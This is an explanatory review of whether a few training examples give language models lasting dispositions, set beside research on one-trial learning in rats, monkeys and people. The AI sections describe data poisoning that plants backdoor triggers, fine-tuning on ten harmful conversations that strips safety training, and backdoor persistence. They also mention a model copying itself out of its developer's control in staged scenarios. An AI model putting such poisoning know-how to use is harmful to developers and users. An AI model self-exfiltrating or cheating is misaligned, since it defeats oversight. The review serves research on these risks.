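# Can a few training examples give a language model a lasting disposition?

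## What would count as a lasting disposition learned from a few examples?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on examples, usually in enormous numbers. Researchers have also asked whether a handful of documents, ten sample conversations or even a single question can change what a model tends to do, and whether the change outlasts later training. The answer matters to developers because a few well-chosen examples would let them correct a model with little training. It also matters to security researchers, since an outsider might slip a few bad examples into data that a developer collects from the web.

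The published results are hard to compare, since "few", "behaviour" and "lasting" can each mean several things.

### How training changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A model can have anywhere from millions to over a trillion weights, according to the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

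The loss measures the model's error on an example. For text, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is about 4.6 if that probability was 0.01 and about 0.1 if it was 0.9.

A gradient step is one adjustment of the weights. The training program works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in those directions. The simplest form of the rule is θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss on a group of examples (a batch), ∇L is the slope of that loss, and η sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

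A language model produces every answer with the same weights, so a training step on one example can change its answers to other prompts. A few examples might therefore have a wide effect, and later training on something else might undo it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, often trillions of tokens. Post-training is all later training, which turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) express this as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises the sum over all examples of −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ). Here s is a standing instruction to the model, u is the user's message and a is the answer to imitate.

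Preference training uses comparisons between answers rather than example answers to copy. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the older method, in which a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons.

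In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result can provide the score. Because no one has to write the answers in advance, it is harder to say what counts as an "example".

Any of this further training can use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which reduces how many numbers are trained. The original weights stay fixed, and for each large matrix being adapted, training adjusts two small matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

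Ordinary post-training uses much less computation than pretraining, but much more data than ten examples. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 and the assistant built on it took 3,640 units of computation for pretraining, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes about 14,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning for a European Portuguese model, followed by training on 478,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

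Unlike training examples, examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights. They can change its next answer, but their influence ends when they are no longer in the input.

### Dispositions, strings, facts and skills

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs, including inputs unlike the training examples. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on one exchange, in which a customer asks in French whether the shop opens on Sundays and the assistant replies in French that it opens at ten. If the model now repeats that reply word for word when asked the same question, it has memorised a string. If it gives ten o'clock as the Sunday opening time however a customer phrases the question, it has learned a fact. If it can now write French but couldn't before, it has gained a skill. If it now answers all customers in their own language, for example by replying in German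 to a German letter about a refund, it has acquired a disposition.

One exchange could hardly teach a model French, but it might change when a model that already knows French uses it. Experiments can measure a skill separately from the tendency to use it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The model began 39% of its answers with step-by-step reasoning before training, and all of them afterwards. When Sheikh forced it to reason first, it solved about 95% of the test problems both before and after training, so the training had changed its tendency to reason first but not its skill at solving the problems.

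It is harder to tell a disposition from a narrow habit by looking at the training data. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics answers that ended with the result in a box. On questions about other subjects, such as gift advice, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer also began with a sentence stating that the writer always boxes the final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for that. Testing the model only on mathematics questions would not have shown the difference between the habit and the disposition.

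### What "a few examples" can mean

The size of a training set can be measured by its number of distinct examples, presentations, gradient steps or tokens, or by its share of all the training data. A distinct example is an item counted once, however many times the model trains on it, and each of those times is a presentation. A set can be tiny by one measure and large by another.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted hidden triggers with 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. This was 0.00016% of the training text for their largest model, which had 13 billion weights and trained on about 260 billion tokens. For a model with 600 million weights, trained on about 12 billion tokens, it was 0.0035%. The same number of documents therefore made up a share more than twenty times larger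 in the smaller model's training text.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, on only harmful conversations. One run used ten conversations for 5 passes, or 50 presentations. Each batch held all ten, so there were only 5 gradient steps. The share of harmful test requests whose answers received the most harmful grade rose from 0.3% to 50%. With 100 conversations it reached 80%, but that run also had ten times as many presentations and steps, so we can't tell how much of the further increase came from more varied examples and how much from more training.

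The smallest number of distinct examples is one. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a single prompt to make a model more willing to decline unanswerable questions. The model produced 32 answers to that prompt at each of 10 steps, for a total of 320 samples. Their comparison run used 1,120 prompts with one answer each, which is about a thousand times as many prompts but less than four times as many samples. The model's answers to unanswerable test questions averaged about 4,500 tokens before training and 2,100 after. If its answers during training were about as long, the single-prompt run involved between 0.7 and 1.4 million tokens, more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

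| Training set | Distinct examples | Presentations | Gradient steps | Share of the run's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, planted documents | 250 | 250 | at most 250 that include one | 0.00016% to 0.0035% |
| Qi and colleagues, smallest set | 10 | 50 | 5 | all |
| Li and Gu, single prompt | 1 | 320 | 10 | all |
| Sheikh, repeated solutions | 579 | 4,480 | 140 | all |
| Sheikh, solutions seen once | 4,480 | 4,480 | 140 | all |

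It is not yet clear which of these quantities determines whether a model learns the behaviour. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more planted samples in total when each batch contained more of them. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on planted samples, however many samples there are.

What counts as an item is also partly a choice. Li and Gu's 320 samples share a prompt but have different answers. Here, the prompt counts as the distinct example and each sampled answer as a presentation, though Sheikh's results, described below, suggest that fresh answers and repeated ones can have different effects.

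### A ladder of tests for durability

A claim that a behaviour lasts has to name the later training that it lasts through. Four kinds of test form a rough ladder.

The mildest test is unrelated clean training, further training on data that contains none of the examples that installed the behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy call erosion under such training "wash-out". The test needs a control, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes models that never had the behaviour. For example, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to stop following misleading hints in a prompt, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. On Google's Gemma model, the improvement from the various methods seemed to shrink by 19% to 45%. But the original model also became more prone to follow hints after the same fine-tuning, and once this drift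 was subtracted, the loss was indistinguishable from zero.

Realistic post-training is a harder test because it puts the model through the stages a developer would use. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks removed most of the behaviour, and the reinforcement learning that followed left most of the remainder in place, so testing only one stage would have given the wrong idea of their combined effect.

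Counter-training goes further by using examples chosen to oppose the behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) starts with a model trained to cheat by following cues that point to a wrong answer. One remedy is to train the model on 1,000 new questions that contain such cues, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. This is a demanding test of whether the cheating lasts, but it requires the developer to know which cues to include.

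The highest standard is whether a behaviour that seems to have gone can be brought back quickly. The same experiments try to bring the cheating back by resuming training on the original cheating data and by training on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. A quick return suggests that the earlier training left something behind. Sheikh saw this in the model that had trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.0% after one epoch of unrelated instructions, and much further after harsher training. Five gradient steps of reasoning training restored nearly all the accuracy lost in the harsher training. A sensible comparison is with a model that never had the behaviour. If that model needs only six steps to learn it, recovery in five is little evidence that the earlier training left something behind.

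Whatever the kind of later training, the amount also matters, and long clean training may remove more of a behaviour than brief counter-training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of safeguards meant to withstand malicious fine-tuning, treats the length of that fine-tuning as under the attacker's control. It also cites earlier work on two such safeguards, in which changing the random seed or the learning-rate schedule was enough to reverse the original finding. Surviving one run of one length is therefore fairly weak evidence that a behaviour is lasting.

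### What an attack success rate measures

Many of these experiments measure an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the unwanted behaviour appears. For a backdoor, these test inputs contain the trigger. Zhan and colleagues also measure a false triggering rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the same behaviour appears. A model with 100% on both has no backdoor in the usual sense, because it misbehaves whether or not the trigger is present.

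The rate is an estimate from a sample. If a behaviour appears on 20 of 100 triggered inputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, so small changes between stages of training may be noise.

A rate measured right after training doesn't show how durable a behaviour is, because no later training has happened yet, and it also predicts durability poorly. Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, using several mixtures of planted and clean data. Every mixture brought the success rate close to 100%, but the rates then fell at different speeds under clean training. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The rate is a poor predictor partly because it can't rise once the behaviour appears on every test input, even if the backdoor gets stronger, and Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors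 tend to survive fine-tuning better.

### Three separate questions

The evidence concerns how few examples are enough to produce a change, how broadly the change spreads beyond inputs like the training examples, and how long it lasts under further training. An impressive result on one of these questions does not answer the other two.

The number of examples does not determine how broad the learned behavior is. De la Fuente and Conmy got a habit or a disposition from the same boxed answers, depending on one added sentence. The number also does not determine how long the behavior lasts, at least for the reasoning that Sheikh studied. One model saw 4,480 solutions once each, and another saw 579 solutions repeatedly, with the same total number of presentations and gradient steps. They scored about the same when training ended, but only the model that repeated solutions got worse during a later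 epoch of training on unrelated instructions. A third model worked through the same 579 problems about eight times, with a new solution each time, and also lost nothing. The loss came from repeating the same texts, not from the small number of problems.

Breadth does not guarantee durability either. De la Fuente and Conmy examined two versions of a model that other researchers had trained to answer in light of a philosophy of impermanence. In both versions, the training had reduced harmful, self-interested actions in staged scenarios, such as the model copying itself out of its developer's control. After further harmless fine-tuning, one version had lost 88% of that improvement at its worst point. The other, which had first been trained on documents about the philosophy, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of the losses are uncertain, but a test of breadth before the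 later training would not have shown which version would lose more.

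## What do animals and people learn from a single experience, and does it last?

Psychologists have long asked how few experiences an animal or person needs to learn something, how widely that learning generalizes and how long it lasts. Most of their experiments use Pavlovian conditioning. The experimenter presents a cue, such as a tone, and follows it with an outcome, such as an electric shock, until the animal responds to the cue alone. Each pairing is a trial. In extinction, the experimenter presents the cue repeatedly without the outcome, and the learned response declines.

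Until the 1960s, many researchers assumed that an animal could learn to connect any cue it noticed with any outcome that mattered to it, and that all such connections were about equally easy to learn. If so, studies of rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking keys could reveal general laws of learning. Experiments on rats that fell ill after drinking did much to overturn this assumption.

### Taste and illness, light and shock

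John Garcia and his colleagues came across what psychologists now call conditioned taste aversion while studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. They found almost no effects, except that the rats drank less. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes how this happened only when the rats drank from plastic bottles in the radiation chamber, not when they drank from glass bottles in their home cages. The researchers suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight flavour. When they sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, drinking fell sharply.

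Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats would learn to avoid any cue paired with illness or shock. Each time a rat licked the spout, it tasted saccharin and also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the taste and the light-and-noise cue separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

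The crossed design matters because it rules out simpler explanations. If tastes were just easier to notice than lights, the shocked rats should have avoided the taste too. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, give the general test for a selective association. If V(cue, outcome) is the strength of learning from a pairing, then three things must hold:

- V(taste, illness) > V(light, illness)
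- V(light, shock) > 0
- V(taste, shock) < V(light, shock)

The second condition shows that the rat can learn about the light at all, and the third shows that taste isn't the better cue for every outcome.

Garcia and Koelling's experiment used several trials, though it is often taught alongside one-trial learning. It also had no control groups, so there was another possible explanation for its result. A recent shock might make a rat wary of lights and noises for a while, and a recent illness might make it wary of new tastes. If the trials came close together, this temporary wariness could look like selective learning. Miller and Domjan showed in 1981 that the wariness exists. Rats shocked immediately before a test avoided a light or a noise, whichever was new to them, but rats shocked five minutes earlier did not. Rats injected with lithium, which makes them ill, avoided saccharin 35 minutes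 after the injection but not six hours after.

They then ran the experiment with a single trial. Every conditioned rat received both shock and illness, on different days, so the rats differed only in which of the two was paired with the cue. For three days in between, the rats spent time in the chamber without the cue, shock or illness, to remove any fear of the chamber itself.

| Cue on day 1 | What followed it | Day 2 | Aversion to the cue on day 6 |
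|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Illness | Shock | None detected |
| Light | Shock | Illness | Almost complete |
| Light | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |
| Saccharin | Illness | Shock | Almost complete |
| Saccharin | Shock | Illness | None detected |
| Saccharin | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |

One trial was therefore enough to produce a strong aversion, provided that the cue and the outcome belonged together, as taste and illness do. The evidence is good but comes from few laboratories. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full crossed design, five of them from his own group, compared with about three thousand published reports of taste aversion.

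The rats' learning also affected more than one kind of behaviour. In experiments Miller published in 1984, rats that had learned to avoid a taste also kept away from the place where the spout had been. When the experimenters put saccharin directly into their mouths, rats that had been ill gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins. Rats that had learned to fear a noise froze when they heard it. These results are unlikely to be just an artefact of measuring how much a rat drinks.

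Adult rats might have learned from past meals that tastes predict how their stomachs will feel. Domjan and his colleagues tested this with five-day-old rats. Pups that age can't yet see or hear, so the cues were saccharin in the mouth and a smooth cardboard floor. Pups made ill avoided the taste but not the cardboard, while pups given shocks avoided the cardboard but not the taste. One-day-old pups gave similar results, and they had had little time to learn this pattern from experience.

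Rats can also learn a taste aversion when illness follows the taste by hours, whereas in most conditioning a delay of even a few seconds weakens learning. Long delays can work when the outcome is good, too. Garcia (1981) describes rats short of thiamine, a vitamin, that drank sweet water and then received a thiamine injection. They later drank more of the sweet water, and delaying the injection by 30 minutes made little difference.

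One explanation is that during the gap after a new drink, the rat gradually learns that the drink is safe, which weakens any later aversion. Rats that drank a solution twice before a single poisoning did learn less aversion than rats that drank it only on the second occasion. A single harmless drink also had a lasting effect, making rats less prone to develop an aversion to that solution for at least three weeks.

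Learning selectively and learning across a delay are separate abilities, however. The one-day-old pups already learned selectively, but they learned to avoid saccharin only if the illness-inducing injection came immediately afterward. An injection 30 minutes later did not make them avoid it.

### Seligman's continuum of preparedness

The American psychologist Martin Seligman drew these findings together in his 1970 paper "On the Generality of the Laws of Learning", which proposed a continuum of preparedness. Animals learn prepared associations from little experience. Unprepared associations, such as those in standard laboratory experiments, take more trials. Animals learn contraprepared associations only with great difficulty or not at all.

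Seligman's examples go beyond rats and food. Pigeons start pecking a lit key when grain follows the light, even if pecking doesn't affect whether the grain comes. Cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs do not learn to yawn for food. He classed the pairing of taste and shock as contraprepared in rats. That may be too strong, since other researchers have used shock to teach rats to avoid a taste under different conditions.

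In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), Seligman recalled eating filet mignon with béarnaise sauce one evening in 1966 and vomiting about six hours later. From then on the sauce tasted foul to him, but he did not come to dislike the steak or the white plates he ate from. He soon learned that a stomach flu was going around, but this did not change the aversion, and he still had it thirteen years later.

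The story combines four claims about prepared learning that experiments have to test separately: that it is fast, often needing a single trial; that it is selective, attaching to the sauce and not the plates; that it resists extinction; and that reasoning doesn't remove it. Seligman also speculated that prepared associations might follow different laws of learning. According to Öhman and Mineka, researchers on animal learning criticised that idea early on and have paid it no serious attention since the 1970s, while selectivity has held up across many species and kinds of learning.

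The thirteen years are weaker evidence for resistance to extinction than they may seem. People usually stop eating a food they dislike, so the aversion may last for years because they never have the harmless meals that could weaken it. To measure resistance to extinction, an experimenter has to present the cue repeatedly.

### Fear of snakes, in monkeys and in people

Seligman extended the theory to phobias in 1971. People develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights much more often than of electrical outlets or hammers, although modern life gives them more chances to be hurt by an outlet. He suggested that evolution had prepared primates to fear what had threatened their ancestors. In three later studies of 206 patients in all, in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland, raters judged that most of the objects the patients feared were probably dangerous to people who lived before modern technology.

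Preparedness could explain this pattern, but so could culture, since people hear that snakes are dangerous long before they meet one. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka avoided this problem by using laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had never seen a snake. In experiments published in 1990, the monkeys watched videotapes of another monkey, edited so that the same frightened behaviour seemed to be a reaction either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower version did not become afraid of flowers.

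In a further experiment, monkeys learned to use the videotaped flowers and snakes equally well as signals for food, so the flowers were not simply a poor cue. The study is therefore strong evidence that fear learning is selective. It doesn't show that a single experience is enough, because the monkeys watched the tapes over several sessions.

The best-known evidence in people comes from the psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues. In a 1975 experiment, they showed volunteers pictures for eight seconds each and gave an uncomfortable but not painful shock as the picture disappeared. Some volunteers saw pictures of things people commonly fear, such as snakes, and others saw neutral pictures, such as houses. Each group received either one shock or five. The researchers then showed the picture ten more times without any shock and measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly.

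After one shock, volunteers who had seen feared pictures, such as snakes, still responded more strongly during those ten presentations than control groups that had received no pairings. Volunteers who had seen neutral pictures, such as houses, did not, even after five shocks. Volunteers also rated only the feared pictures as more frightening after the conditioning than before it.

Ten presentations in one session are a short test, though, and skin conductance also reflects attention and interest. Richard McNally reviewed the field in 1987 and judged resistance to extinction to be the best-supported part of the theory, with much weaker evidence that people acquire such fears faster. In his 2016 review, he described replications of the resistance finding as inconsistent, and noted a suggestion that people may simply be better at telling the picture paired with shock from the one that wasn't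 when both show feared animals.

In 2018, Åhs and colleagues systematically reviewed 23 studies of skin conductance responses to pictures of snakes and spiders. In only 10 of the 27 tests did these responses resist extinction significantly more than responses to neutral pictures. The reviewers concluded that the effect replicates poorly and suspected that journals had favoured the early positive results from Öhman's group.

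Counting significant results can mislead, however, because a study with few participants will often miss a small real effect. Del Giudice reanalysed the same studies in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*. After correcting how the review had classified two of them, he counted 11 significant results in 26 tests. He then looked at how the significant p-values were distributed. If there were no real effect and no selective reporting, they would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, but a real effect produces more of them close to 0. He found more of them close to 0, so selective reporting alone probably doesn't explain the positive findings.

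But the effect he estimated was small. Whether or not a picture showed a snake or spider accounted for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in responses, and only 1.2% once he left out the studies by Öhman's group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, a study would need 100 to 230 participants, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two pictures were related, but the median study had 54. Del Giudice concludes that the data tentatively support the hypothesis, but that preparedness may be too weak to account for phobias.

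This is a reasonable reading. Rats showed almost total avoidance after one trial, whereas Öhman's finding in people, if it holds, is a modest difference in how quickly a mild response fades. Some reviews still treat Öhman's finding as settled. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, for example, reports that fears of snakes, spiders and angry faces appear to form faster and resist extinction more than other fears.

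More recent experiments also cast doubt on the claim about reasoning. Researchers conditioned people to fear pictures of snakes, spiders and pointed guns, then told them that no more shocks would follow. This reduced their fear of all the pictures, with no difference between the animals and the guns. The result fits the explanation that these fears depend on what people have learned to expect from dangerous things. But that explanation doesn't easily account for the laboratory-raised monkeys, which had no such knowledge.

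### One terrifying trial

Öhman's volunteers chose a shock they could tolerate. In 1964, Campbell, Sanderson and Laverty published a much harsher experiment. They sounded a tone while the drug succinylcholine paralysed men who remained conscious. For about a minute and a half, the men could not move or breathe, and they later said they had thought they were dying.

One such trial was enough to give the men a skin conductance response to the tone. Over the following weeks, the researchers played the tone 100 times without the drug. The response did not extinguish, and in most of the men it grew stronger.

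Evolution is unlikely to have prepared people to fear a tone, so the result suggests that a severe enough outcome can produce fast, persistent learning even without such preparation. But the result comes from a handful of men, and no ethics committee would now allow anyone to repeat the experiment.

The men were alcoholic patients who volunteered after hearing that the experiment had to do with a possible treatment for alcoholism. The researchers did not warn them what the drug would do, because a warning would have made the experience less traumatic. The psychologist Herbert Kelman cited the case in a 1967 article as an example of how far researchers had gone in deceiving their subjects.

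### Why an extinguished response can return

Most learned fears decline when the feared outcome stops occurring, but four kinds of evidence suggest that the animal keeps much of the connection between the cue and the outcome.

Ivan Pavlov observed that an extinguished response often returns after a rest, with no further training, which is called spontaneous recovery. In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal encounters the outcome again without the cue, for example a shock with no tone. In rapid reacquisition, new pairings of cue and outcome restore the response faster than the original pairings created it, although relearning can be slow under some conditions.

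The psychologists Mark Bouton and Dale King studied renewal in an experiment published in 1983. Rats learned to press a lever for food and then learned that a tone signalled a shock. A frightened rat stops pressing, so the drop in pressing measures its fear. The rats then underwent extinction, hearing the tone without the shock, some in the same chamber and others in one that looked and smelled different. Fear declined at about the same rate in both groups. When Bouton and King tested all the rats in the original chamber, the tone frightened those that had undergone extinction in the other chamber, while the rest stayed fairly calm.

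A change of chamber brought the fear back, so extinction had not erased the link between tone and shock. Bouton and King checked whether the chamber itself frightened the rats, but did not find enough fear of it to explain the result. Bouton proposes that the rats also learned that no shock follows the tone in the chamber where extinction took place. The tone then has two meanings, and the surroundings help determine which one controls the response. The second meaning depends more on where and when the animal learned it, so the original fear tends to return in a new place or after a long time.

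Something similar happens with threats that people seem to find frightening from the start. *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* describes a two-day online study in which participants rated larger, apparently closer images as more threatening. The difference shrank during extinction but came back strongly in later tests of spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, even among participants who had learned that the larger images were relatively safe.

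Extinction may still erase part of a memory, since a returning response is often weaker than the original. Age seems to matter too. Kim and Richardson reported in 2007 that extinguished fear returned in rats about 23 days old but not in rats a week younger. In adult animals, though, the disappearance of a response is poor evidence that the memory has disappeared.

A treatment for fear therefore has to work outside the room where it took place, and on the kinds of fear that patients have. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* points out that most extinction studies use arbitrary cues such as shapes or lamps, whereas people with anxiety disorders usually fear things that carry some real or apparent threat. A method that improves extinction when the cue is a lamp may be less effective for a fear of spiders.

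### Can a memory itself be changed?

The main evidence that a stored memory can be altered comes from research on reconsolidation. A new memory takes some hours to stabilise, which requires cells to make new proteins. The reconsolidation hypothesis is that recalling the memory can make it unstable again, so it has to stabilise a second time. Interfering during that period might weaken the memory itself.

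In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux studied a fear that rats had learned from a single pairing of a tone and a shock. A day after the pairing, they played the tone once as a reminder and immediately injected the amygdala, a brain region central to fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, the rats froze much less when they heard the tone. Rats that received the drug without the reminder were as afraid as before, so the drug alone had not damaged the memory or the ability to feel fear.

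The drug may have made the memory harder to retrieve without erasing it. In 2004, Lattal and Abel gave mice a similar drug after reminding them of a place where they had received a shock. The mice showed less fear at first, but the fear had returned on its own three weeks later, so the drug had not erased the memory.

The drug is too toxic for people, so researchers looked for gentler methods. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that the timing of extinction training alone might be enough to stop a fear from returning. Their volunteers learned to fear a coloured square and had extinction training the next day. Some saw the square once as a reminder ten minutes before the training, and their fear did not return the day after. The fear did return in volunteers who were reminded six hours before the training and in those who had no reminder.

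This would be a simple way to change a fear, but the effect has replicated poorly. When Chalkia and colleagues reanalyzed the original data in 2020, they found that the result depended on which participants the original researchers had excluded. Their own preregistered replication found no lasting benefit from the reminder. In 2017, Luyten and Beckers also failed to reproduce the effect in rats. However, a 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto found a small to moderate benefit across the human studies then available.

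Results with propranolol, a common heart drug, have also been inconsistent. Merel Kindt and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who took it around the time of a reminder later showed no startle response to a picture they had learned to fear, although they still remembered that a shock had followed it. The same laboratory did not find the effect in a 2014 experiment.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a reminder makes a memory open to change only under certain conditions, such as when the reminder contains some surprise. They may be right, but if researchers can identify those conditions only after seeing whether the method worked, a failed replication can never count against the hypothesis. The rat experiments with protein-blocking drugs make it plausible that some memories can be weakened at their source, but there is not yet a dependable way to do this in people.

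### How a single event can change a brain cell

Behavioural experiments show that one event can be enough for learning, but not how brain cells could store it so quickly. Hebbian plasticity, the best-known account of learning in the brain, does not easily explain this. In Hebbian plasticity, the connection between two cells strengthens when they are active within a fraction of a second of each other, and laboratory demonstrations usually require many repetitions.

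Katie Bittner and colleagues described a faster process in 2017, which they called behavioural time scale synaptic plasticity. They recorded from single cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while mice ran on a treadmill with a track that repeated every lap. Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location.

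Now and then, a cell produced a plateau potential, a large electrical response that lasts much longer than an ordinary nerve impulse and lets calcium into the cell. After a single plateau, a previously silent cell could become a place cell, firing on later laps near the spot where the plateau occurred. The researchers could also cause this by injecting current into the cell as the mouse passed a location they chose.

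Inputs that arrived within a few seconds before or after the plateau grew stronger, even if they had not helped cause it. A running mouse covers a good distance in that time, so one plateau could link the cell to a whole stretch of track. The effect was stronger for inputs that came before the plateau, so the cell tended to start firing before the mouse reached the place where the plateau had occurred. In slices of brain tissue, where the researchers could control the timing more precisely, five pairings of weak input and a plateau produced a large change.

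The time window is seconds long, far shorter than the hours between a taste and an illness. No one has shown that this process underlies taste aversion or learned fear, but it does show that a brain cell can change what it responds to after one event. In a later paper, published in 2021, Aaron Milstein and colleagues found that the change is also easy to overwrite. When they triggered a plateau at a different point on the track, the cell's connections for the old location weakened, those for the new one strengthened, and its firing moved towards the new place.

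## Can a single training example change how a model behaves?

A language model can learn something from training on an example once, but a model trained once on each of thousands of different examples may memorize them all without changing how it handles other inputs. To find out whether one example can produce a disposition, researchers train a model on that example alone, usually many times, and test it on different inputs.

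### Remembering a question after one exposure

In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) brought rapid memorisation to wide attention. They fine-tuned a model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. Training loss normally falls gradually, but theirs fell in steps, from 0.8 to 0.5 as the second epoch began and from 0.5 to under 0.2 as the third began, and hardly changed in between. They suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same steps with different training code.

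They then trained a model for two epochs with the questions in the same order each time. Within each epoch, the gradient steps grew and then slowly shrank. In the second epoch, the loss fell sharply on questions the model had first been trained on when the steps were large, and rose again on those it had first been trained on when the steps were small. The simplest explanation is that the model memorised individual questions after one presentation, and memorised them better when the steps were larger.

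The sudden improvement was confined to questions the model had already seen, so it is not evidence of a disposition. The loss on those questions fell sharply, while the loss on new questions rose because the model had become very confident and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. In another run, accuracy on new questions kept improving even as the loss on them rose, so memorisation did not stop the model from learning something more general.

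Later work shows that how fast a model masters its training examples is a poor guide to what else it has learned. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on eight problems and found that the models that mastered them fastest improved least on new problems. Memorised text can also cause problems later, as Sheikh found with repeated solutions.

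### One problem with a missing premise

Li and Gu's experiment on declining unanswerable questions is probably the clearest case of one distinct example producing a disposition. In their training problem, the price of a payphone call drops to 20 cents a minute after 16 minutes, and the model has to find the cost of a 36-minute call. The problem can't be solved because it leaves out the price of the first 16 minutes. The original version gives that price as 25 cents a minute, so the answer is $8.

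Models that reason in writing before they answer often write that a question lacks information they need, then guess anyway. One test question was what six weeks of physical therapy cost at $125 an hour. Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, wrote that the question didn't give the number or length of the sessions. It then assumed one hour a week and answered $750.

The training method is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model writes answers and a "teacher" model supplies a target for every token. Here, both are copies of the same model. Each of the ten updates works like this:

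1. The student receives only the payphone problem and writes 32 answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. Its prompt adds a two-sentence instruction to answer a question if the information given is enough, and otherwise to abstain. At every point in the student's answers, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in each answer so that long answers don't dominate.
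4. A gradient step changes the student's weights to narrow the gap, and the student then writes new answers.

For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_student(v) log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)],

where t runs over positions in the answer and v over all possible next tokens. Suppose that, at some point, the student gives a probability of 0.8 to a word that begins a guess and 0.2 to one that begins an admission that information is missing. If the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7, that position contributes about 0.53. Where the two copies agree, the contribution is zero. The strongest corrections therefore come at the points where the student starts to guess and the teacher would not.

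The teacher never writes an answer, and nobody tells it whether the problem is solvable. Both copies start with the same weights, so at first they disagree only because of the instruction. Training builds the instruction's effect into the student's weights, so the student behaves as if the instruction were present even when it isn't. Li and Gu acknowledge that this works only if the original model already responds to the instruction.

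The models were tested on 744 questions from seven benchmarks in mathematics, history and graduate-level science, and 404 of the questions were unanswerable. A response counted as correct if it gave the right answer to an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one.

| Correct responses | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| Original model with the instruction in its prompt | 75.5% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
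| Trained on 1,120 problems, once each | 75.4% | 82.8% | 84.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 73.1% | 86.6% | 87.4% |

In the two larger models, training on one arithmetic problem had a larger effect than the instruction itself or a pass over 1,120 problems. The effect also extended beyond arithmetic. On the unanswerable questions from the graduate-level science benchmark, the 4-billion-weight model's abstention rate nearly tripled, to 72.5%.

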